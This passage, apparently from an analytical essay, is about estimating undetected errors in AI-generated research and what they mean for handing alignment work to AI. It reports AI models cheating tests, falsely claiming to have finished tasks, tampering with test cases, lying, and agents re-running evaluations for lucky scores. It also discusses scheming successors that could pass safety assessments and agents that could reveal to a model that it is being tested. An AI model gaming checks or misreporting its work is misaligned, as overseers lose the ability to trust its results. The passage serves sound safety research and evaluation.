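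If researchers used the planted bugs to measure *d* for these models, they would underestimate *p* by only about 5%, because *d* is close to 100% either way, but their estimate of *U* would be less than a third of the true figure. The error in *p* is larger for weaker reviewers. If the journal's checker catches 70% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones, the true *p* is 33.3% instead of 16.7%, and *U* is 20% instead of 5%.

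*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) gives an extreme case. One program checked whether every number in a research report matched its source. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or run log, but none of 25 reports in which the same wrong result appeared in the report, the file and the log. Measuring *d* only on the inconsistent reports would have given 100%. An AI model that read the same 25 reports flagged 23 of them, 21 for a sound reason.

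Natural errors are not always harder to find, though. Researchers can measure *d* on mistakes already found in published work. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 such errors from 83 papers, using withdrawn preprints and PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers. It included only errors that the original authors acknowledged. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them.

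*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) later tested AI reviewers on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from this collection's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single pass, and Google's reviewing system, which runs the same model many times on different parts of a paper, found 89.7%. These scores aren't comparable with o3's, because the test used only a subset of the errors and the grading was more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, finding 45.2% of the mathematical errors planted in astrophysics papers even with detailed instructions. One likely reason is that errors serious enough for a correction or retraction are more glaring than many of the planted ones.

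A detection rate measured on known errors probably overstates the rate for unknown ones, since somebody had already noticed every error in Son and colleagues' collection. They also left out errors that a reader could identify only with outside data or code, so the collection can't be used to measure how often reviewers miss a leaked test set.

The false-alarm rate can be wrong too, because some papers assumed to be sound may have defects. Dong read every flag on the supposedly clean items in two studies and found that the AI auditor had pointed out real defects in them. If the checker's real false-alarm rate were 5% instead of 10%, the journal's estimate of *p* would rise from 16.7% to 23.1%. A published paper is therefore a poor substitute for a sound one unless someone has examined the flags on it.

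### Two reviewers and the errors they share

Capture–recapture needs no planted errors. It uses the overlap between two reviewers who read the same paper independently. Suppose one finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the errors in the paper, the total is 24/0.6, or 40. In general, if the reviewers find *a* and *b* errors with *c* in common, the estimated total is

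*ab*/*c*.

Between them, the two reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 errors, so about four remain.

The mathematician George Pólya proposed this estimate for proofreaders in 1975, according to *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025). *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method further back, to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord, and to Lincoln, who independently used it for waterfowl in 1930. Biologists using it catch some animals, mark and release them, and see what share of a later catch has marks. Software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

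The method's main weakness is that it underestimates the total when some errors are easier to find than others, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones and the overlap is large. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, concluded that software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions and that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults. Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared several versions of the method using data from real inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the underestimate could be substantial. They recommend a version that allows for differences in how easy errors are to find. Most papers have two to four reviewers, at or below the minimum of four.

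Planted errors can be used to test the method because their true total is known. In one of Dong's studies, 140 data sets contained a planted fault. A program based on the data's documentation flagged 92 of the faulty data sets and an AI auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so 45 were flagged by both. The estimated total is 92 × 65 / 45, or about 133. That implies that both missed 21 faults, but they actually missed 28.

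The method works much worse with two AI reviewers. Applied to SKEPTHICAL and Claude Code on the astrophysics papers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, it would give a total of about 155 planted errors, about nine of them missed by both reviewers. The real figures were 177 and about 31. A program that checks documentation and a model that reads text find faults in different ways, so the overlap in the faults they find is much more informative than the overlap between two language models.

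The estimate can also be too high when reviewers divide a paper between them, or each mention only a few of the faults they noticed, because they then overlap less than their ability would suggest. Applied to the paragraphs that AI and human reviewers commented on in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the formula would give about 50 paragraphs per paper that deserve a comment, including 19 that nobody commented on. These figures mean little, since the two groups were partly looking for different things.

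False alarms also inflate the estimate, because two reviewers seldom make the same one. If six of the 30 reported errors in the first example and six of the 24 were false alarms, all outside the overlap, the estimate would be 24 × 18 / 18 = 24 errors instead of 40. Someone therefore has to confirm the reported errors before using the formula.

### Full audits of a random sample

In a full audit, auditors draw papers at random, rerun the code, reanalyse the data and check the sources. The audit covers naturally occurring errors, including some that no reader of the manuscript could see.

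Papers may have flaws even if an audit finds none. Suppose auditors would find a flaw in a share *C* of all papers. The chance that they find none in 30 random papers is (1 − *C*)³⁰, which drops below 5% once *C* exceeds 9.5%. So if auditors find no flaws in 30 papers, the 95% upper bound on *C* is about 10%. If they find none in *n* papers, the bound is about 3/*n*.

This bounds the caught-error rate *C*, not the error rate *p*. If the audit catches half of flawed papers, *p* could still be about 20%. To lower the bound on *C* to 1%, the auditors would have to check 300 papers and find no flaws. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimated that a proper human review takes three working days per paper, so this would take one person about four years, and a full reanalysis would probably take longer.

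A cheap checker can make a small audit more informative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method called PPI++, which starts from the auditors' result and adjusts it for how typical their sample was. Suppose the checker flags 20% of 1,000 papers, and auditors examine a random 100, of which the checker had flagged 17. They find 15 flawed papers. The sample seems to have been slightly cleaner than average, so the estimate becomes

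15% + *λ*(20% − 17%),

where *λ* is a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With *λ* at 0.5, the estimate is 16.5%. Nobody has to plant errors for this, and a poor checker makes the estimate less precise without pushing it in one direction. It still includes only flaws that the auditors can find.

The sample also has to be random. Kapoor and Narayanan could re-run only the civil-war studies whose authors had shared complete code and data, and those authors may be more careful than others. Samples of volunteers may also be unrepresentative. Before the submission deadlines of two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, Google offered authors a free check by its reviewing system, which reviewed more than 4,700 papers. When Jayaram and colleagues surveyed the authors afterwards, 11.6% of 124 STOC respondents and 35.4% of 733 ICML respondents said the system had found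 a significant error in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. If the respondents were typical, about a third of the ICML drafts had such an error. If none of the authors who didn't respond had one, the share for both conferences together would be about 6%. Many of these errors could also be fixed without giving up the claim, so they would not count toward *p*.

### Questions with a withheld answer

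Researchers can avoid the auditors' blind spots by giving agents problems whose answers are already known. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute suggest using research projects that people finished after the agent's training data ends. The agent can't have learned the result in training, so researchers can compare its answer with the real one. They also suggest tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Researchers can then measure how well non-experts review by checking their verdicts against the experts'.

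Suppose agents work on 100 finished projects, and reviewers who don't know the answers reject some of the results. The answer key then shows that 20 results were wrong and that the reviewers had rejected eight of them. So *p* is 20%, *d* is 40% and *U* is 12%. The agents made these errors themselves, so the main objection to planted errors doesn't apply.

Such tests have other weaknesses. An agent with web access may find the published answer. Most finished projects are ones that worked, and agents may do worse on questions that led nowhere and were never written up. Fewer projects are suitable for each new model, because its training data reach closer to the present. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that some experiments could use weaker models with older training data, for which more finished projects are available, but those models may not make the same kinds of mistake as the newest ones.

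The answer key can be wrong too. In Mahmud's original set of 120 circuit designs, six of the "buggy" versions worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of simulator quirks. Mahmud removed these six, which had accounted for half of the bugs the models seemed to miss.

Other data sets mark where the error is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five of them, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the artificial language Lojban. Each has hard questions with long solutions, which experts either confirmed as correct or marked with the specific errors. For some of the flawed solutions, the researchers asked models to introduce a flaw, and experts checked and sometimes rewrote the result, so these solutions share the weakness of planted errors.

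Marking the error matters because a reviewer can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. Mahmud checked the explanations behind 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts and found that 94% identified the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest reviewer, called 74% of the buggy circuits buggy and correctly explained the defect in only 41%. Counting verdicts alone would have greatly overstated its detection rate.

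### Errors that surface later

Some mistakes are found years after publication, when another team fails to replicate a result or the authors retract the paper. Counting these takes little work, but the count depends on how long people have had to find the mistakes.

Suppose that 10% of the papers published each year are flawed and that people discover a fifth of the undiscovered flaws each year. The table shows what a count at the end of 2026 would give.

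| Published at the end of | Years since | Flaws discovered | Papers known to be flawed | Papers actually flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 67% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 2023 | 3 | 49% | 4.9% | 10% |
| 2025 | 1 | 20% | 2.0% | 10% |

The share of papers known to be flawed falls by 70% between 2021 and 2025, although research has not improved. A fairer comparison would look at papers at the same age, for example by comparing the flaws known in 2021 papers at the end of 2022 with those known in 2025 papers at the end of 2026. Even this assumes that people find flaws as quickly as they used to. If they start running AI checkers on published papers, they will find flaws sooner, and recent papers will look worse than older ones did at the same age.

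Discovery also takes very different amounts of time in different fields. Bowkis and colleagues argue that later work corrects errors well in fields where hypotheses are easy to test, such as physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. Even in physics, correction can be slow. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and the field gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Comparing papers of the same age doesn't help with an error that a whole field shares, because the error goes unnoticed in papers of every age.

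Replicators also choose which results to repeat, and they probably prefer prominent or surprising ones. The share of replications that fail is therefore not an estimate of *p* for a whole field.

### What a claim that slop is falling should report

Anyone who claims that slop is falling should estimate *p* and *d* at both dates, for the same kinds of error and on the same kind of output. Reusing an old value of *d* can reverse the result. Suppose the journal's checker flags 20% of papers in one year and 14% two years later, after authors have switched to a stronger model, with a false-alarm rate of 10% both times.

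| | Flagged | Detection rate *d* | Error rate *p* | Undetected *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 70% | 16.7% | 5% |
| Two years later, with the old *d* | 14% | 70% | 6.7% | 2% |
| Two years later, with *d* measured again | 14% | 30% | 20% | 14% |

If the checker still catches the same share of flawed papers as before, the error rate seems to have fallen by 60%. But if it now catches only 30% of them, the error rate has risen and undetected errors have nearly tripled.

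Reusing *d* is valid only if the checker does equally well on papers by both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls this condition judge invariance. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that checkers missed a larger share of stronger models' mistakes on short problems, which suggests that the condition often fails. Kim and colleagues had to make a similar assumption when they used the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct for the errors of an AI judge that decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. They measured the judge's error rates on pairs that included AI reviews and assumed, without testing, that the rates also held for pairs of human reviews.

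The kind of output has to stay the same because the benefit of better review depends on how many papers are flawed. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) proves that, once *p* and the flagged share *F* are fixed, the detection rate determines the error rate among the papers that nobody flagged:

*R* = *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *F*).

If the journal's checker flags 20% of papers, a ten-point rise in its detection rate lowers *R* by about 2.1 points when 16.7% of papers are flawed, but by only 0.6 points when 5% are. Comparing routine papers from one year with ambitious ones from the next would confuse changes in the work with changes in the review.

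## What does this mean for handing alignment research to AI?

Developers can trust AI with alignment research sooner on questions where an experiment can show that a result is wrong than on questions where only expert judgement can. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to tell whether they do. An undetected error in this field can do more harm than in most others, because it may lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

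### Each generation helps to align the next

In 2023, OpenAI announced a team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever that aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. According to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team wanted to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as a human one and use it to solve the rest of the problem.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a general version of the plan to criticise it. An existing model, Agent N, works with human researchers on ways to align its more capable successor, Agent N+1. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. At first, people choose the research questions and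 write the assessment. Later, agents do most of this, and people judge the results much as a funding body judges the work it has funded.

Bowkis and colleagues consider agents that are not scheming but whose research looks convincing and contains undetected errors, so the developer wrongly believes that the next agent is safe. They set aside two other ways the plan can fail. An early agent could scheme and sabotage the research, or nobody could find a way to align the next agent, in which case the developer would know.

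This is the undetected error rate *U* of safety assessments, and even a low rate adds up over generations. If each assessment had a 2% chance of wrongly approving a scheming successor, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten successive assessments would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. After a wrong approval, the error rate would probably be higher, because a scheming agent would be helping to write the later assessments.

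### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria of success, and experts agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks have no such criteria, though people may still judge them well. For example, anyone can see whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it show one. The dangerous tasks, which they call hard-to-supervise, are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On these tasks, *d* is low, and extra reviewers add little because they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

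Bowkis and colleagues argue that a safety assessment depends on at least two such tasks: deciding what an experiment shows about alignment, and combining many uncertain results into one probability. Researchers can measure a model's capabilities with a benchmark, but they can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see whether it takes it. They therefore study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activity. The first task is then to judge how much these substitutes reveal about the real system.

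Crisp work also involves judgement calls. An agent that searches for misbehaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up each test and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. Agents may eventually invent the measures of alignment too, and a flaw in a measure would affect all the research that tries to improve scores on it.

### Why the errors may be harder to spot

Alignment research by humans contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-generated research may be harder to find. The last column of the table is an assessment of the evidence, based on earlier sections.

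| Reason | How errors would escape notice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training rewards what human judges approve, so the errors left are the ones judges miss | One experiment with small models, which other researchers dispute |
| Alien mistakes | Agents make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't look for them | Illustrative examples |
| Correlated research | Agents share weights, training data and methods, so the same error recurs in many papers | Measured overlap between models' errors on test questions and in reviews |
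| Research volume | An assessment draws on far more papers, with more hidden connections between them | Mostly argument |
| Arguments beyond human understanding | People can't follow the reasoning, so they can't find the flaw | Argument about future systems |

An alien mistake can be simple. An agent might name the file for a test of scheming "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer could easily correct this but might never look at the file name. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could recognise a test from clues that a human reviewer wouldn't think to check.

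Bowkis and colleagues cite two measurements of misbehaviour in current models, both on coding tasks designed to be impossible. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misreport their work when they cannot succeed. But the conditions were extreme and the developers caught the misbehaviour, so the figures are evidence about *p* under those conditions, not about *d*. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch today, but predict that errors will become harder to catch as agents take on less checkable work.

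### Ten papers with one assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how agents behave, for example that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, none of the ten papers is good evidence.

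Suppose, for illustration, that researchers initially think there is a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that Agent N+1 is scheming. Ten papers each report a test that a non-scheming agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent passes all ten with probability 1/1,024. Ten passes would then reduce the odds of scheming to about 0.00024, or a probability of about 0.02%.

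Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case a scheming agent passes every test. The probability that a scheming agent passes all ten is

0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101.

The probability of scheming falls only to about 2.5%, a hundred times the estimate we would get by treating the papers as independent. Ninety more papers built on the same theory would lower it only to 2.4%, but one equally strong paper that didn't depend on the theory would halve it. Reviewers who read the papers one at a time would find no errors, since each result is correct as far as it goes.

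Some of these connections are easy to see, such as two papers that use the same technique to examine a model's internals. Others are unstated, and new ones can appear suddenly. Ten papers might reasonably leave out gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training, until Agent N+1 becomes able to do it. Developers could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, but then the assessment depends on the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from engineers who write safety cases, some of whom use a network of probabilities to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. This method helps only with dependencies that somebody has thought of.

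### Why trial and error may not be safe

Scientists usually correct such errors by building on a result and seeing it fail. In alignment, that failure could be the release of a misaligned AI, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers might not get a second attempt. Nobody can test this argument yet, because it concerns systems that don't exist. Developers can still learn by trial and error from today's models. Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in these models is often easy to catch, since they frequently state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive in obvious ways. They worry that a method that works on these models may fail on a superhuman one.

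If trial and error is unsafe, agents have to do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time. One approach is to train them on a similar task that people can score and hope the skill carries over. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict bad measurements. People also can't check whether the skill carried over unless they can judge the harder task.

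The other approach, scalable oversight, uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, often by breaking it into smaller questions. In debate, one such method, two AIs argue and a person judges the point that decides the argument. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgement. Debate also treats a claim as a chain of deductions, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, as in the ten papers.

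### The case for optimism

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. He divides research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work by whether a single number, such as a benchmark score, goes up. In normal science, such as biology, people interpret experiments, make predictions and run further experiments, and Carlsmith considers their record fairly strong. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can only think and argue, and their record looks much weaker.

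Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science. He also expects companies to work on evaluating AI-generated research because they want to automate biology and other sciences, and the methods may carry over to alignment. Automated researchers could then run large numbers of experiments on the methods people use to evaluate conceptual work, including scalable oversight and the study of models' internals. These experiments could show which evaluation methods to trust, though they would not settle the conceptual questions.

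He adds several qualifications. People who judge a colleague's research usually have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do it well, and such evidence is harder to get about an AI. The economically important fields might be automated too late to help. He also accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

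Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues on this last point. They disagree mainly about how much difficult conceptual work has to happen before AI can do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do most of it themselves, with experiments supplying the rest. If he is wrong, developers will need AI agents to help with conceptual work before anyone can evaluate how well the agents do it.

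Leike, who has since joined Anthropic, offers a different reason for optimism in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Some early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning behaved badly. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered with test cases and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Leike argues that models have since become more aligned and that the problem increasingly looks solvable. But he doesn't call it solved, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying that people "have to actually keep doing the work". Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also reports that more capable models are more aligned on several measures, but finds the improvement too small given the higher stakes.

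A fall in measured misbehaviour, like a fall in complaints about slop, could mean that there are fewer problems or that the problems are harder to detect. One reader asked Leike whether developers might be treating only the symptoms while subtler problems grow. Leike replied that he would be sceptical if automated audits were the only evidence, but that fixed tests, interpretability tools, researchers' investigations and everyday use by millions of people support the same conclusion. He added that researchers who tried to create misaligned models found it hard, and could then remove the misalignment with further training. Evidence from several sources is much stronger than evidence from ten papers that share an assumption, provided that the sources would not all miss the same problem.

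### The reply about correlated errors

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, argued in a reply to Leike's post that people can trust science because independent groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because individual scientists have excellent judgement. If one model, or a few closely related ones, does most of the research, that protection disappears.

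Pfau also argued that nobody can check the judgement calls separately, because an agent makes dozens of them whenever it writes a program or chooses what to plot. He expects agents' judgement to become less reliable as they move beyond what people can do, because there will be less human work to learn from.

Leike agreed that correlated errors are a concern, but expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so that they can notice such errors and instruct the agents to avoid them. He thinks most small judgement calls don't matter much. He argued that an AI researcher of human ability doesn't have to go far beyond human examples, and that working out how to go further can be its job. But he conceded that getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's biggest weak points, and that there has been little progress on it.

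Leike's answer depends on people noticing the shared error, that is, on *d*. That seems reasonable for an error that makes an experiment fail, since someone will investigate, but nobody has a reason to look for an unstated assumption behind ten successful papers.

### Slop as a route to catastrophe

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, raises a similar worry in his work on slop. He builds on John Wentworth's argument that catastrophe is more likely to come from convincing but wrong research than from a scheming AI. In this scenario, a laboratory asks an early, powerful AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI gives a plausible answer that doesn't work, the laboratory accepts it and speeds up AI development, and by the time anyone notices the mistake it is too late.

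Demski's evidence is his own experience of asking models for new proofs. Claude 3.5 was the first whose proofs fooled him for a while. OpenAI's o1 seemed better, but its proofs were more convincing and he needed longer to find the holes. These are one person's impressions of models that are now old, but they fit the studies of short problems described earlier. Demski concludes that researchers should try to make AI less sloppy, for instance by making it aware of the limits of its knowledge, even if this also makes it more capable.

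One critic objected that a sloppy AI is simply a weak one. If its safety ideas sound good but don't work, its ideas for making AI more powerful should fail in the same way, so a laboratory would never reach superintelligence with its help. Demski answered that a laboratory can quickly test whether an idea improves a model in the short term and discard the ones that fail, but long-term effects, including many effects on safety, are much harder to test. On his account, an AI could help build powerful systems and still mislead people about their safety, even if it put equal effort into capabilities and safety research.

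The critic also doubted that slop is the real problem. If AI cannot solve alignment in time, people may build superintelligence anyway, whether the AI gave them a wrong answer or admitted that it had none. Human researchers can also convince themselves of bad solutions without AI. Demski thinks it would be much better for the AI to admit ignorance than to give a convincing wrong answer, but he agreed that the difference matters less if laboratories ignore that admission.

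A third objection is to Demski's proposal to make AI less sloppy. The critic thinks that the main thing AI still lacks before it becomes dangerous is the ability to understand complex subjects correctly, so making it less sloppy would bring the danger forward as fast as it helped safety. Demski accepts that research on reducing sloppiness would probably speed up AI in general, but he expects laboratories to race ahead anyway and would rather they made fewer mistakes as they do.

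### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), an Anthropic Fellows Program project, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested automated researchers on work that benchmarks can measure. They chose such work partly because of the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, since a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a method works.

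Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten failures in small open models, one failure at a time:

- sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief)
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests
- obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool output
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success)
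- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a way to train the model further, ran it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. The score was the fraction of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one that the training closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

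The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. The researchers then tried the methods on another benchmark, which the agents had not optimised for, and the top-scoring method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model. A selected method for each failure also did better in nearly all comparisons under Petri, a tool in which an AI invents new scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour, and these methods still worked on larger models.

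For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

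### Could a method satisfy only the measure?

Chen and colleagues also gave agents just one benchmark to improve. Agents working on hidden instructions closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, their winning method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the result worse on the other (−11.9%). Three larger teams worked on jailbreaks with one benchmark each. All three improved their own score, but the winning methods barely changed the average result on the measures they had not optimised.

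These methods looked successful on the optimised score, but the held-out benchmarks showed that they were not. So a check that an author cannot optimise against can detect this kind of error at a high rate, even when the author is a capable agent making hundreds of attempts.

Other checks in the study were weaker. To protect general abilities, Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the model's score fell by more than chance could explain. On a test of following instructions, the chosen models' scores fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Every model passed, but the test had only 200 questions and could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say this check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities were unchanged.

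Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating after each run and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent evaluated the same model again in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported method. The 2.4% covers only the cheating they caught, and they say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In a test closer to the plan, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, against 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent was optimising against this audit, so the result is weaker evidence than the held-out results for the small models. In the Petri tests of the small models, a Claude model was both auditor and judge, and it may share some blind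 spots with the agents.

Overall, the study supports Carlsmith's view that AI can do empirical alignment research, at least for known failures with good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues note that it doesn't test the claim by Bowkis and colleagues about hard-to-supervise work.

### When a lower error rate can be trusted

The two kinds of work differ in what a developer can infer from the errors caught. Suppose held-out tests reject 5% of an agent's training methods, catching 90% of the faulty ones and never rejecting a sound one. Then 5.6% of the methods are faulty, and only 0.6% are faulty and undetected. If the rejection rate later halves, researchers can run the tests on methods they know to be faulty, confirm that the tests still catch 90%, and conclude that the error rate has halved.

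Suppose experts also reject 5% of an agent's arguments about safety, but nobody knows how many bad arguments they miss. If they catch 70% of the bad ones, about 2% of all the arguments are bad and undetected. If they catch 10%, that share is 45%. A later fall in rejections would be just as hard to interpret. Testing on finished research projects with withheld answers could narrow the range, but no finished project contains the answer to whether a particular superhuman system is safe.

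Developers could therefore delegate measurable work first and have people judge what the results mean for a release decision. Human effort would probably be most useful for finding assumptions that many results share and designing experiments that don't depend on them. Agents could still propose such experiments, since people can check whether an experiment avoids an assumption more easily than whether a whole assessment is right.

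Even measurable work depends on a judgement that the tests cover what matters. Chen and colleagues could draw on years of published benchmarks for their ten failures. But a failure that first appears in a more capable model has no benchmark yet, so someone has to recognise it before an agent can be told to fix it.
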